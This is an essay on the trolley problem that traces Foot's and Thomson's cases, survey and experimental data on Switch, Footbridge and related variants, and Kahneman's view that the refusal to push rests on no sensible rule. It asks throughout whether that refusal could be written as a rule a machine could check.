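# Can the Refusal to Push a Man off a Bridge Be Written as a Rule for Machines?

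## The footbridge case and what a machine rule would have to do

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy about killing one person to save several. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Either act kills one person and saves five, but people approve of diverting the trolley far more often than of pushing the man.

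The judgement that pushing the man is wrong is usually an intuition, meaning that it comes to mind quickly and without conscious reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that this intuition follows a poor rule about direct physical violence, and that no sensible rule could replace it. If he is right, anyone who wanted a machine to share the human refusal to push would have no principle to give it.

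### How Foot and Thomson arrived at the pair

The trolley problem began as an example about a tram in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Foot (1967) examined a principle that Catholic writers used to decide which operations a surgeon may perform on a pregnant woman. Edmonds (2025) notes in *Thought experiment 10* that Britain legalised abortion that same year.

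The principle, the doctrine of double effect, depends on a strict sense of "intend". People intend what they aim at, whether as an end or as a means, but not what they merely foresee, however certain it is. Under the doctrine, a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even when the same harm would be impermissible as an intended means. The doctrine does not permit every unintended harm, however. Foot's example is merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous. They don't want anyone to die, but they are still murderers, because earning a living cannot justify the deaths.

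Foot used two cases to show the doctrine's appeal. In one, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. Most of us would tell the driver to steer but would be appalled at the judge. The doctrine explains this by distinguishing a harm that is a means, which the plan works through, from a harm that is a side effect, which the plan would work without. If the lone workman found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would be glad, whereas the judge needs the innocent man to die and would have to try again if the hanging failed.

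Foot then gave up the doctrine as the explanation. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death does not help save the five, so it is a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the difference between injuring people and failing to help them matters more. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge would injure someone in order to help others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

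The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added the man on the bridge to Foot's cases in a 1976 article, which also gave the trolley problem its name. She first challenged Foot with the case of Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has died of shock. The lecture notes *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote it in full. If Frank turns the trolley, he kills one person, and if he does nothing, he only lets five people die, so by Foot's principle he should do nothing. Thomson thought that anyone who would let a driver turn the trolley would let Frank turn it too. In the bridge case, George could save five people by shoving a fat man into a trolley's path. One of MIT OpenCourseWare's reading questions on the article is why George must let his five die when Frank need not. Thomson's answer at the time was that Frank does something to the threat, while George would be doing something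 to a person.

Nine years later, Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the passenger with a bystander who happens to be near a switch, which is the form of Switch that most later writers use. She also described Footbridge at length, and everybody she asked said that pushing the man was impermissible. As Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, notes, she stated the official problem differently on the two occasions, but both times the contrast was with a surgeon who cuts up one healthy man to supply organs to five patients. Switch and Footbridge make a sharper contrast because both involve the same trolley, the same five people and a single bystander. Counting deaths gives the same answer in both cases. So does the principle that killing is worse than letting die, since the bystander in each case either kills one or lets five die. The two most obvious moral considerations therefore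 don't explain the difference between the cases.

### Six test cases

Two cases are too few to test a rule, since a rule based on almost any difference between them would separate them. Thomson's article supplies a third, Loop. Two more, Trapdoor and Collide, come from experiments in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009), which uses other names for them. The sixth, Rescue Push, is a control.

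- In Switch, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where one person stands. The trolley kills the one, and the five live.
- In Footbridge, someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. His body stops the trolley, which kills him, and the five further down the line live.
- In Trapdoor, the heavy man is standing on a trapdoor in the bridge, and someone throws a switch that opens it. He drops onto the track and stops the trolley just as in Footbridge, but nobody has touched him.
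- In Loop, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line ahead of the five. Someone diverts the trolley as in Switch, and the five live only because it hits the one person on the loop and stops there.
- In Collide, someone has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch in time, and a man is in the way. The runner knocks him off to his death, though his body plays no part in stopping the trolley.
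- In Rescue Push, a man is standing in the trolley's path and someone shoves him clear. The fall hurts him, but he lives.

The set of cases separates two features that Footbridge combines. Greene and colleagues use the term personal force for force on the victim that the agent's own muscles generate, as in pushing by hand or with a pole. Pulling a lever that drops someone doesn't count, because gravity moves the victim. Footbridge, Collide and Rescue Push all involve personal force. In Footbridge, Trapdoor and Loop, a man's body stops the trolley. Only Footbridge has both features. A rule against pushing will therefore wrongly forbid the rescue in Rescue Push and will not cover Trapdoor.

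### What people say about them

The largest survey comes from the Moral Machine, a website for collecting opinions on self-driving cars that also offered visitors three classic trolley cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people in ten languages. Each person saw all three cases in random order and chose what a man in blue should do.

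| Case | Share choosing to sacrifice one for five (average of country figures) |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

Fifty-one per cent for Footbridge is far from Thomson's "everybody". The sample probably explains part of the difference. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in an optional questionnaire, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues cite other data in which roughly 45 to 60% of people born after 1990 accept such sacrifices. The format may matter as well. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found that people who consider Switch and Footbridge together tend either to approve of acting in both or to reject it in both. The Moral Machine's visitors saw the cases one after another, which could have narrowed the gap between their responses to the two.

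The order of the three cases is much firmer than the percentages, and was the same in all 42 countries. The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a separate study, by Bago and colleagues, in which people favoured the sacrifice more in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries tested. That study had more than 27,000 participants, according to *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others?*, a notice from ELTE, a Hungarian university whose researchers took part. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) found that both English and Chinese samples were more willing to sacrifice one person with a switch than with a push. The difference between Switch and Loop is less secure. In an earlier project covering 19 countries, which Awad and colleagues summarise, it was statistically significant in only 11.

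Philosophers disagree even about Switch. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 63% of 1,736 respondents would turn the trolley and 13% would not. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* says that Thomson later no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution, which, by her own earlier argument, would forbid the bystander to use the switch.

### From a list of forbidden acts to a rule

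Suppose an engineer wants a robot never to do what the agent does in Footbridge. The quickest way is to list forbidden acts, starting with "do not push people off bridges". But that rule doesn't cover shoving a commuter off a platform to stop a train, tipping a hiker over a cliff edge to block a runaway cart on the path below, or toppling a worker from a ladder into a machine to jam it. The engineer can add platforms, cliffs and ladders, but the list will still omit other things people can fall from.

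Longer lists of places don't help with a variation Thomson describes. The fat man is leaning on a low handrail, and wobbling it would be enough to send him over. Nobody pushes him, and wobbling a handrail is harmless in itself, but Thomson thinks doing it here is as bad as shoving him. She reasons that an agent's means include everything the agent must bring about for the plan to work, and this plan works only if the man topples. She warns against treating an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure", which is how the engineer has treated every act on the list.

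The alternative is a machine-recognisable rule, which is a general condition that a machine can check against its own description of a situation, including situations nobody listed. A first attempt, which need not mention bridges or pushing, might forbid putting people in the way of something deadly, without their consent, so that their bodies stop it.

In the ladder case, the robot begins with observations, which are only camera images and distances. From these it builds a description: a woman is on a ladder beside a conveyor belt, a heavy load on the belt is moving towards five of her colleagues, and if the robot tips the ladder she will fall into the rollers and jam them. It then checks the description for the features in the rule. Tipping the ladder would put her in mortal danger, she hasn't agreed to it, and the load would stop because of her body. Together, these features mean that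 the robot may not tip the ladder.

Much of the difficulty is in how the case is described. If the description contains only "agent pushes man", Footbridge and Rescue Push are the same case, and no later check can distinguish them.

A camera also cannot record whether the load stops *because of* her body. That depends on what would happen if things were different, so computing it takes a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The model can be used to work out the effect of changing something. Thomson offers a test of this sort, on which an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person gone out of existence just beforehand.

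Let A = 1 if the agent acts, M = 1 if the man is there, and S = 1 if the five survive. In Switch the equation is S = A, because the trolley leaves the main line whether or not anyone is standing on the side track. In Footbridge it is S = A × M, because pushing stops the trolley only if there is a man to push. If the agent acts and the man is absent (A = 1, M = 0), the five still live in Switch but die in Footbridge. The equation doesn't depend on whether anyone touches the man, since Trapdoor has the same equation as Footbridge without physical contact, and Collide has the same equation as Switch despite it. Loop also has the same equation as Footbridge, which is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, since Thomson and most of the Moral Machine's visitors would turn the trolley there.

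### Four tests for a candidate rule

A machine could follow all these steps with a bad rule. A good rule has to match people's judgements, be computable from what the machine knows, extend to cases it doesn't list, and be justifiable.

No yes-or-no rule can match everyone's judgement on Footbridge when the public is evenly split. A fairer test is whether the rule accounts for how the cases rank by approval and which changes to a story raise or lower it. Even then, someone has to decide whose judgements count and whether people should see the cases one at a time or together.

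Thomson's own solution does well on matching but is hard to compute. She held in 1985 that one may make a threat to five people threaten one person instead, provided the means do not infringe any stringent right of that person. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes such a right, and turning a trolley does not. But she took this as a starting point that a theory of rights would have to explain, and she did not expect the key concepts to be precise. She wrote of precision, "There isn't any to be had." She was satisfied if the concepts were unclear only where the right thing to do was also unclear. A person can accept that, but a program needs some way to get from its description of a case to an answer, or at least to a probability. Intention raises a similar problem, because a machine that plans its own actions can check which harms its plan relies on, but it has to guess at other people's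 plans.

A rule that gives the right answers in trolley cases can still fail when it is extended to other cases. Foot's hospital gas case has the same equation as Switch, because the five patients live whether or not the sixth is in his room. A rule that forbids only the use of a person's body would therefore permit the hospital to make the gas, which Foot and Thomson both think is wrong. None of the six test cases would have exposed this fault.

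In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) separates two problems that go by that name. The descriptive problem is to explain why people approve of some of these trades and not others. The normative problem is to say when they should approve. Solving the first also solves the second only if the features that influence people's judgments are, on reflection, ones that should. Greene doubts that personal force is such a feature. He suggests that if a friend called from the tracks for advice, you would hardly ask whether your friend would have to push someone or flip a switch. A rule based on personal force might predict people's reactions well without there being a good reason for a machine to follow it. "Save the greater number" has the opposite problem. It is general and easy to compute, and utilitarians have long defended it, but it would have the machine push the man.

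## Kahneman on the reaction and the rule behind it

Kahneman would not have accepted "save the greater number" as the answer. He predicted that people would never live with a moral system that approved of pushing the man, yet he thought nothing justified their refusal to push. He said both in a conversation in London in September 2006, which the philosopher Voorhoeve published in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (2009). Four years before the conversation, Kahneman had won the Nobel Prize in economics for work, much of it with Amos Tversky, on the predictable errors in people's quick judgements.

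### The argument over the man on the bridge

Voorhoeve had asked for an intuition that reflection does not shift, and Kahneman chose Footbridge. He said that people who judge the case follow a rule that direct physical violence against an innocent person is unacceptable, and that the more directly physical the violence is, the worse the act. On reflection, Kahneman thought this was a poor rule because it doesn't seem to pick out anything that matters morally. But he expected people to follow it anyway every time they faced a single case. He could imagine blaming a person for failing to divert the trolley in Switch, but not blaming anyone for leaving the man on the bridge.

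Voorhoeve doubted that physical contact fully explained people's objection. He guessed that they would still object in Trapdoor, and proposed a different principle to explain why. Much like the doctrine of double effect, the principle sometimes allows a lesser harm as a side effect of pursuing a greater good, but forbids using someone harmfully as a means. Unlike the rule about violence, it contains a recognisable moral idea, that innocent people are not there for others to use without their consent.

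In his answer, Kahneman traced the aversion to a feeling about causes. People feel that they play a more direct part in the man's death if they push him, or use a lever that moves him towards the train, than if they use a lever that moves the train towards him. He thought that calling the death in Switch an unintended side effect relies on an intuition about causality, which he did not find morally compelling. He therefore found it hard to believe that the two cases differ in any way that matters.

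This answer changes the rule from a ban on direct violence to a ban on moving a person towards the danger. The first barely covers Trapdoor, where nobody touches the man, but the second covers it fully. The two men discussed only Switch, Footbridge and Trapdoor. The other verdicts in this table follow from the wording of the three rules.

| Case | No direct violence (Kahneman) | No moving the person into danger (Kahneman's answer) | No harmful use as a means (Voorhoeve) |
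|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Footbridge | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Trapdoor | Objects less | Forbids | Forbids |
| Loop | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Collide | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Rescue Push | Depends on what counts as violence | Allows | Allows |

Loop is useful here because the agent moves the trolley towards the man, as in Switch, but needs his body to stop it, as in Footbridge. If people mainly objected to harmful use, they would dislike Loop about as much as Footbridge. The Moral Machine's visitors treated it more like Switch, so Kahneman's account predicts their answers better than Voorhoeve's principle. But Kahneman's account doesn't explain the smaller drop in approval from Switch to Loop, which may be due to harmful use.

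Kahneman treated "side effect" as if it were a name for feeling less directly involved. But applying Thomson's test of whether the plan would work without the man doesn't require consulting a feeling. The test separates Switch from Loop, even though the agent pulls the same kind of lever in both. Even if felt directness fully explains people's reactions, the distinction between means and side effects could still matter morally. To show that it doesn't matter, Kahneman would have needed a separate argument, and in the interview he says only that he isn't persuaded.

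### Intuitions that give way and intuitions that do not

Voorhoeve then concluded that if killing one to save five is right in Switch, and Footbridge is no different, a person on the bridge should overcome an irrational repugnance and push. Kahneman rejected this conclusion because, although consequentialism, the theory that one should always bring about the greater good, seemed to him "a pretty good story", his intuitions in its favour were weaker than his intuition against pushing the man. He granted that his position was incoherent, but he thought coherence was impossible, because people start from strong intuitions that contradict one another and no way of sorting them out is uniquely reasonable.

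Kahneman divided moral intuitions into three classes. Some have the form of a sensible rule, and he put the approval of diverting the trolley in Switch among these. Others have no sensible rule behind them, but people drop them easily when they conflict with a sensible one. The third class also has no sensible rule behind it, but people keep these intuitions anyway, and Footbridge was his prime example. He did not believe that a sensible rule was producing the reaction or that anyone could invent one to justify it.

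As a contrast, Kahneman described a survey in Canada in which people took offence at car insurers who charged more in areas with many accidents. They thought a premium should depend only on the driver's own behaviour. But they also accepted that premiums should follow the probability of an accident, and they could see that the area affects that probability. Kahneman said people can learn to recognise the intuition behind their objection as a mistake.

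Unlike his other remarks, Kahneman's claim that no acceptable system could condone pushing was a prediction. He called it sociological and psychological, and said he was not stating moral knowledge. The prediction looks too strong today, given that about half of the Moral Machine's visitors chose to push. But they were answering a question on a website, and Kahneman was talking about a system that people would have to live under.

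### Why people may not know what moves them

Kahneman's confidence that the reaction has no good reason behind it comes from his general view of the mind. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, Kahneman (2011) sorts mental operations into two kinds. System 1 operations are automatic, effortless and often unconscious, such as seeing at a glance that a woman is angry. System 2 operations are slow, deliberate and follow rules, such as working out 17 × 24. He admits that the brain doesn't contain two such systems, but he describes them as characters because people easily remember what a character is like.

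Inferring causes and intentions is part of System 1, Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. Babies under a year old who watch one shape chase another on a screen expect the chaser to take the most direct route, as if it were trying to catch up. If adults infer causes just as automatically, a person could feel that they had directly caused the man's death before reasoning about whether the push is permissible.

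In *Indignation*, Sunstein and Kahneman (2007) compare moral anger to a fear of spiders. They point out that spiders look dangerous to people because people fear them, not the other way around. An indignant person may likewise find reasons after the fact, or find none and remain just as indignant.

Kahneman's favourite evidence is a study by the psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland. They described a man who was shot in the arm by a robber in a grocery store, and asked how much compensation he should get. Some respondents read that this was his regular store. Others read that he was there for the first time because his regular store was closed, and their median award was $100,000 higher. Sunstein and Kahneman explain that it is easier to imagine an unusual event not happening, which makes the story of the unfamiliar store more poignant. But when respondents saw both versions and were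 asked whether a compensation board should pay different amounts, 90% said that it should not. Poignancy had raised the awards, though few people thought it a good reason to pay more.

Kahneman used this result against the philosopher Frances Kamm, who imagines a case vividly, waits for a judgement to come, and then looks inward for the factor behind it. He trusted the judgement but not the introspection, because when people are asked why they judge as they do, they give an explanation that may not be the actual cause. He compared Kamm to a man under post-hypnotic suggestion who opens a window when somebody claps, and then explains that the room felt warm. Voorhoeve objected that hypnosis shows only that introspection sometimes fails. Philosophers also check whether the factor they have found makes a difference in other cases.

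Kahneman replied that comparing cases changes how people judge them. Philosophers look at cases side by side, but in ordinary life people meet them one at a time. With Sunstein, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov, he had found that people recommend different punishments for business fraud depending on whether they consider it alone or compare it with bodily injury. A shocking fraud stands out among other frauds but looks milder next to an injury. Voorhoeve thought this favoured comparison, which seems to catch mistakes. Kahneman partly agreed, but pointed out that people who have to live under a rule will meet its cases singly, and a contrast that impresses a philosopher may mean nothing to them.

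Unlike the grocery-store effect, the reaction to Footbridge persists when people compare the cases. Comparison may narrow the gap between Switch and Footbridge, but the Moral Machine's visitors, who saw both, still favoured acting far more often in Switch. One would expect this of an intuition in Kahneman's most persistent class.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman's idea of substitution suggests how a feeling of directness could turn into a moral verdict. People who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing. Kahneman gives an example in a conversation with the philosopher Joshua Knobe, published as *A Characteristic Difference* (Knobe and Kahneman, 2016). If researchers ask people how many dates they had last month and then how happy they are, the two answers correlate very highly. If they ask about happiness first, the correlation disappears. People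 know that romance and happiness are different, but the question about dates brings up a feeling, which they use to answer the next question. Someone asked whether pushing is permissible in Footbridge may likewise be reporting how repugnant it feels.

It is hard to establish that an emotional reaction explains a moral judgment. Kahneman suggested to Knobe that people call a criminal morally responsible, even in a universe where earlier causes determine everything, because they are angry. Knobe had evidence against this. Patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion give the same answer as everyone else. People also say that someone in such a universe who goes jogging does so freely, though jogging doesn't make them angry. Kahneman moved on to other explanations. He had also offered Voorhoeve no direct test of substitution in Footbridge.

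The best measured case of substitution in moral judgement concerns punitive damages, the money a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment, on top of compensation. Kahneman, Sunstein and Schkade gave people from a Texas jury roll descriptions of lawsuits over injuries from products. In one, a child playing with matches was burned when his pyjamas caught fire, and the manufacturer had known that the fabric did not resist fire well enough. Some lawsuits came in two versions, one with a more severe injury than the other. All participants were told that the victim had already won compensation, so only the punishment was left to decide. One group set the damages, and another rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was.

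Kahneman and a colleague, Frederick, later collected ratings of how bad each injury was, from descriptions that did not mention a lawsuit. They then estimated the outrage that each of the 14 cases would provoke by a single multiplication:

outrage = average rating of outrageousness × average rating of harm

Sunstein and Kahneman report that this number correlated with the average damages at 0.90 for defendant firms of one size and 0.94 for firms of another. Squaring the correlations shows that outrage accounts for 81% to 88% of the variation in average damages between cases. People had apparently decided how much the company should pay by how angry the case made them, a shortcut the researchers call the outrage heuristic.

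The formula works on averages. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, found that people largely agreed about how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it, but the sums they named were erratic. *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, reports that people's judgements on a scale from 0 to 6 were also much the same across race, age, education, wealth and gender. People have trouble turning a feeling into dollars because, as Sunstein (2024) explains in *The outrage heuristic*, a scale of money has no top and no agreed points, so if two groups both rate a case "four", one might award $500,000 and the other $10 million.

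People who punish out of anger also ignore things that a theory of punishment would include, such as the chance of detection. If the aim is to deter, a company with only a 50% chance of having to compensate its victims should pay twice the compensation when it is caught. Sunstein recounts an experiment in which he and his colleagues varied the chance of detection and found that it made no difference to the damages people chose. In another, a strong majority rejected adjusting penalties for the chance of detection.

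Talking it over does not calm people down either. About 3,000 people eligible for jury service judged cases privately, then deliberated in groups of six. Deliberation moved groups further in the direction their members already leaned, whether towards severity or leniency. In the case of a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht, the median award was $450,000 from individuals and $1 million from juries.

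Kahneman drew a practical conclusion from this work that resembles his view of Footbridge. He told Voorhoeve that a policy that merely reflected outrage would be grotesque, but that people will not accept a policy that ignores it. His group therefore recommended measuring the outrage people feel about an act considered on its own, and using it as one input in setting the punishment.

### A good rule in the wrong place

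Sunstein and Kahneman did not settle whether Switch and Footbridge differ in principle. They argued only that automatic intuitions produce the different reactions, and that people then struggle to find a principle that fits them. As support, they cited brain scans by Greene and colleagues, in which areas associated with emotion were far more active when people considered Footbridge. They inferred that human brains are hard-wired to distinguish killing at close quarters from killing at a distance. That goes beyond the evidence, since a scan of an adult cannot show whether the difference is inborn or learned.

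Sunstein went further in an article of his own and denied any difference in principle. He described much of everyday morality as a set of moral heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes misfire. In one experiment he cited, most people preferred a car with a 2% risk of death in a serious crash to a car with a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag would kill them. Sunstein suggested that they were applying a sound rule against betrayals of trust to a device that cannot betray anyone. He argued that the horror of throwing innocent people to their deaths is likewise very good for a society to have, and that it goes wrong only in a story built so that throwing someone saves five.

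If Sunstein is right, a ban on violence against innocents could be a sensible rule even though it gives the wrong answer in the bridge case. Kahneman did not address this possibility when he claimed that nothing could justify the reaction. He looked for a morally relevant difference between the two acts and never asked whether people do better overall by keeping the rule.

Several critics replied to Sunstein's article, and the legal scholar Barbara Fried raised the most basic objection. When people misjudge how many words on a page end in "ing", someone can count the words, but there is no similar check for moral judgments. That makes it hard to tell a rule of thumb that serves some deeper principle from a principle in its own right. Sunstein's standard was that consequences must matter to some degree. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, observed that almost anyone can accept this and still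 think Sunstein's examples contain no mistake. Finding a mistake requires giving consequences enough weight to override other considerations, which many people refuse to do.

John Mikhail, who studies moral judgement by analogy with grammar, complained that Sunstein had a theory of errors but no theory of the ability that produces correct judgements. He did not object to strange cases, since psychologists routinely use artificial stimuli to study the mind. He also thought people respond to a structural difference between the two trolley cases, because the wrong done to the man is a means in one and a side effect in the other. Sunstein doubted that people unconsciously compute anything so elaborate. Even if they do, he added, that would not make their reactions to weird cases reliable.

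The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann proposed a more modest standard, by which a moral judgement is mistaken if the person making it would disown what influenced it. The grocery-store awards fail this test, since 90% of respondents saw no reason for the difference. The footbridge judgement is harder to classify, because Kahneman disowned what he saw as the influence on it but kept the judgement. He isn't unusual in this. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as safe and consensual sex between adult siblings. He reported that none of them, when told that no child could result, had ever said they now saw their mistake.

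### A rule that its followers would reject

Early in the interview, Kahneman mentions that he and Tversky once used the word "intuition" to mean an observer's statement of the rule that appears to generate somebody's judgements, rather than a quick judgement. Such a statement can be accurate, he says, even if the person would reject the rule after considering it. Their example was the law of small numbers, their name for the tendency to treat a small sample as if it were a large one. Someone who follows it might see seven heads in ten tosses and suspect the coin, although a fair coin gives seven or more heads about one time in six. An observer who knows the rule can predict the suspicion, even though no statistician would defend the rule and the person tossing the coin probably wouldn't either.

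When Kahneman says that no sensible rule generates the refusal to push, he doubts that any rule justifies it, since he has just stated a rule that describes it. A rule that describes people's judgements succeeds if it predicts them, including judgements about cases that nobody used in framing it. A rule that justifies them has to supply a good reason, and it can be correct even if people fail to follow it. Kahneman's doubts leave open whether someone could write down a general rule that reproduces the human reaction, and his own account of the reaction implies that there is such a rule.

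His research on fairness shows how far a rule of this kind can go. With the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, he asked residents of two Canadian cities about how firms treat customers, workers and tenants. People thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels during a blizzard. They also thought it unfair to cut wages by 7% when there was high unemployment and no inflation, but fair to raise them by only 5% when inflation was 12%, although workers lose over 6% of their purchasing power in both cases.

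Sunstein and Kahneman summarise these answers with a simple model in which workers and customers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and the firm to its usual profit. A firm acts unfairly if it worsens those terms to increase its profit, but it may pass on losses to protect its usual profit. The model covers rents and peanut butter as well as wages, without a list of goods or trades. It gives more importance to the number on a payslip than to what the wage will buy, which is hard to defend. But a program given the usual terms and the firm's profits could apply the model to a business that the questions did not cover.

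Sunstein and Kahneman give a warning that applies directly to the rule about violence. They describe indignation as a response to an agent who intentionally, and without provocation or adequate reason, makes a victim suffer harm. They offer this as a description of System 1, though it sounds like a moral principle, so every word must refer to something that quick, automatic processes can detect. "Harm" must therefore mean something like a loss compared with what people normally expect, and cannot depend on a legal theory of what they are entitled to.

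Before a machine can use Kahneman's rule, someone must also replace "violence" with conditions on movement, contact, force and injury that the machine can check without first making a moral judgment. If "violence" means any force that hurts, the rule forbids the shove that saves a life in Rescue Push. If it means wrongful force, the machine would have to know that a shove is wrong before it could apply the rule meant to determine whether it is wrong.

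## Pushing as a physical event: force, contact and causal path

Someone who pushes a man off a bridge stands close to him, touches him and moves him by muscular effort. Kahneman's phrase "direct physical violence" could refer to any of these facts, and a machine would need a different measurement for each. Greene and colleagues tested several versions of the Footbridge case to find out which of them people object to.

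### Distance, contact and force

In their story, the man on the bridge is a railway workman with a heavy backpack. A bystander called Joe is too light to stop the trolley, and there is no time to remove the backpack. In one version Joe pushes the workman with his hands, and in another he uses a pole. In the other two he uses a switch, either right beside the workman or some way off, to open a trapdoor. The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, gave each person one version, and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how morally acceptable it would be for Joe to act.

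Comparing the near switch with the remote one tests distance, and comparing hands with the pole tests contact. Neither distance nor contact made a significant difference. Comparing the pole with the near switch tests personal force, because in both versions Joe stands next to the workman without touching him. People found the pole less acceptable by 0.40 standard deviations, a modest effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the near-switch story would rate the action higher than a random reader of the pole story about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if force made no difference.

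Some participants might have objected to the push because they doubted that a body would stop a trolley, so Greene and colleagues asked them afterwards what they thought would really happen. Participants who expected a worse outcome than the one described did give lower ratings, but force still affected ratings after the analysis controlled for this. The researchers admit that participants may have adjusted their expectations to fit a judgment they had already made.

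The result also held in a story without trains, in which someone can save five drowning swimmers only by lightening a speedboat, which means getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. The 91 volunteers used a scale on which 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. On average they gave 2.28 for pushing the passenger overboard by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so hard that he fell off the back. They rated the act less bad when it didn't involve pushing, but still short of permissible.

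These results support part of what Kahneman said. People do think worse of a more directly physical act, if "directly physical" means that the agent's own muscles move the victim. Standing close and touching seem to add nothing.

Voorhoeve's guess that people would still object in Trapdoor has weaker support. Greene's lecture slides, *Human Morality*, put approval at 31% for the push and 63% for the switch in Trapdoor. More than a third of people still withheld their approval for the switch, so Voorhoeve was partly right. But his principle against harmful use treats the two cases alike, so it can't explain why approval roughly doubles.

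### Force counts when the harm is a means

In all four bridge stories the workman's body stops the trolley, so the harm is always a means. To find out whether force matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 other people one of four new stories. Two were Loop and Collide. The third was Loop with a heavy weight behind the person on the side track, so that the weight stops the trolley and the death is a side effect. The fourth was Collide, except that Joe can't just run into the man on the narrow footbridge and has to shove him out of the way and off the bridge to reach the switch.

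People rated the deliberate shove significantly lower than each of the other three cases, which they rated about the same. This is a problem for both of Kahneman's rules, which forbid Collide, because people minded Collide no more than Loop. It is also a problem for Voorhoeve's principle, under which Loop should have seemed worse than the version with the weight.

Some earlier studies had found that Loop did seem worse. Greene and colleagues blame the wording, because the earlier Loop story called the man on the track a "heavy object" and the story with the weight did not. They also calculate that their experiment had a 97% chance of detecting even a small difference.

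They then reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study by Cushman, Young and Hauser, sorting the dilemmas by force and by the role of the harm. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 (3 dilemmas) | 4.53 (5 dilemmas) |
| Without personal force | 3.58 (5 dilemmas) | 4.25 (6 dilemmas) |

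Force lowers the average by 0.66 when the harm is a means. When the harm is a side effect, the average is 0.28 higher with force, but that difference could be chance. Making the harm a means rather than a side effect lowers the average by 1.61 points with force and 0.67 without. The smaller drop is also statistically significant, so in this wider set of stories people do object somewhat to harmful use even when nobody pushes. This restores some support for Voorhoeve's principle.

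The most important cell contains only three dilemmas, and the effect of force on harm as a means is right at the usual threshold for significance. But there is supporting evidence from Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), who tested 46 dilemmas in *Moral judgment reloaded* and found that judgements depended on personal force, intention and how such factors combine.

The deliberate shove is also an awkward example of using someone as a means. Joe needs the man out of the way but doesn't need him hurt, and Joe would be better off if the man had never been there. Thomson's test is whether the agent could have saved the five without the man. By that test, the shove is no more a use of him than the collision is. The same is true of the speedboat passenger, since the boat would already be light enough without him. Yet people condemned both acts. Greene and colleagues counted the shove as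 a means because the plan requires a separate movement that harms the man, but a programmer who relied on Thomson's test would not count it as one.

### Moving the victim or moving the threat

Kahneman's later remark to Voorhoeve was about whether the agent moves the man or the train. *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (2007) reports a test of almost exactly this by Waldmann and Dieterich, two psychologists at Göttingen. They wrote four dilemmas, each in two forms. In the restaurant story, a bomb is about to kill nine guests. In one form, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, someone can throw one guest onto the bomb. The other stories involve a train, a virus and a torpedo.

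Students rated whether the person should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four dilemmas they tended to favour moving the threat and oppose moving the victim. The difference was 1.71 standard deviations, over four times the effect of force in the bridge stories. Part of this difference may come from other ways the two versions of each dilemma differed. For example, the two actions in the virus story were redirecting the virus through a ventilation system and taking a patient's bone marrow in a procedure that would leave the patient paraplegic.

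In a second, cleaner experiment, 123 students each read one of three versions of a scenario. A train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and an employee of the train company can arrange for it to hit a bus with two passengers instead.

| What the employee does | Role of the two passengers | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the train down a side track | Side effect | 4.85 |
| Sends the train round a loop, where their bus stops it | Means | 4.74 |
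| Uses a truck to push cars, which push their bus in front of the train | Means | 3.73 |

The first two ratings are statistically indistinguishable, although students were told explicitly that the train would reach the ten if the small bus were not on the loop. The rating drops only when the employee moves the two passengers. Personal force can't explain the drop, because the truck's engine does the pushing. So what the employee moves must also matter, at least when the people moved are also a means, as they are in all these stories. In Collide, the runner moves the man without using him as a means, and people hardly mind. Like force, moving the victim seems to count against an act only when the plan requires it.

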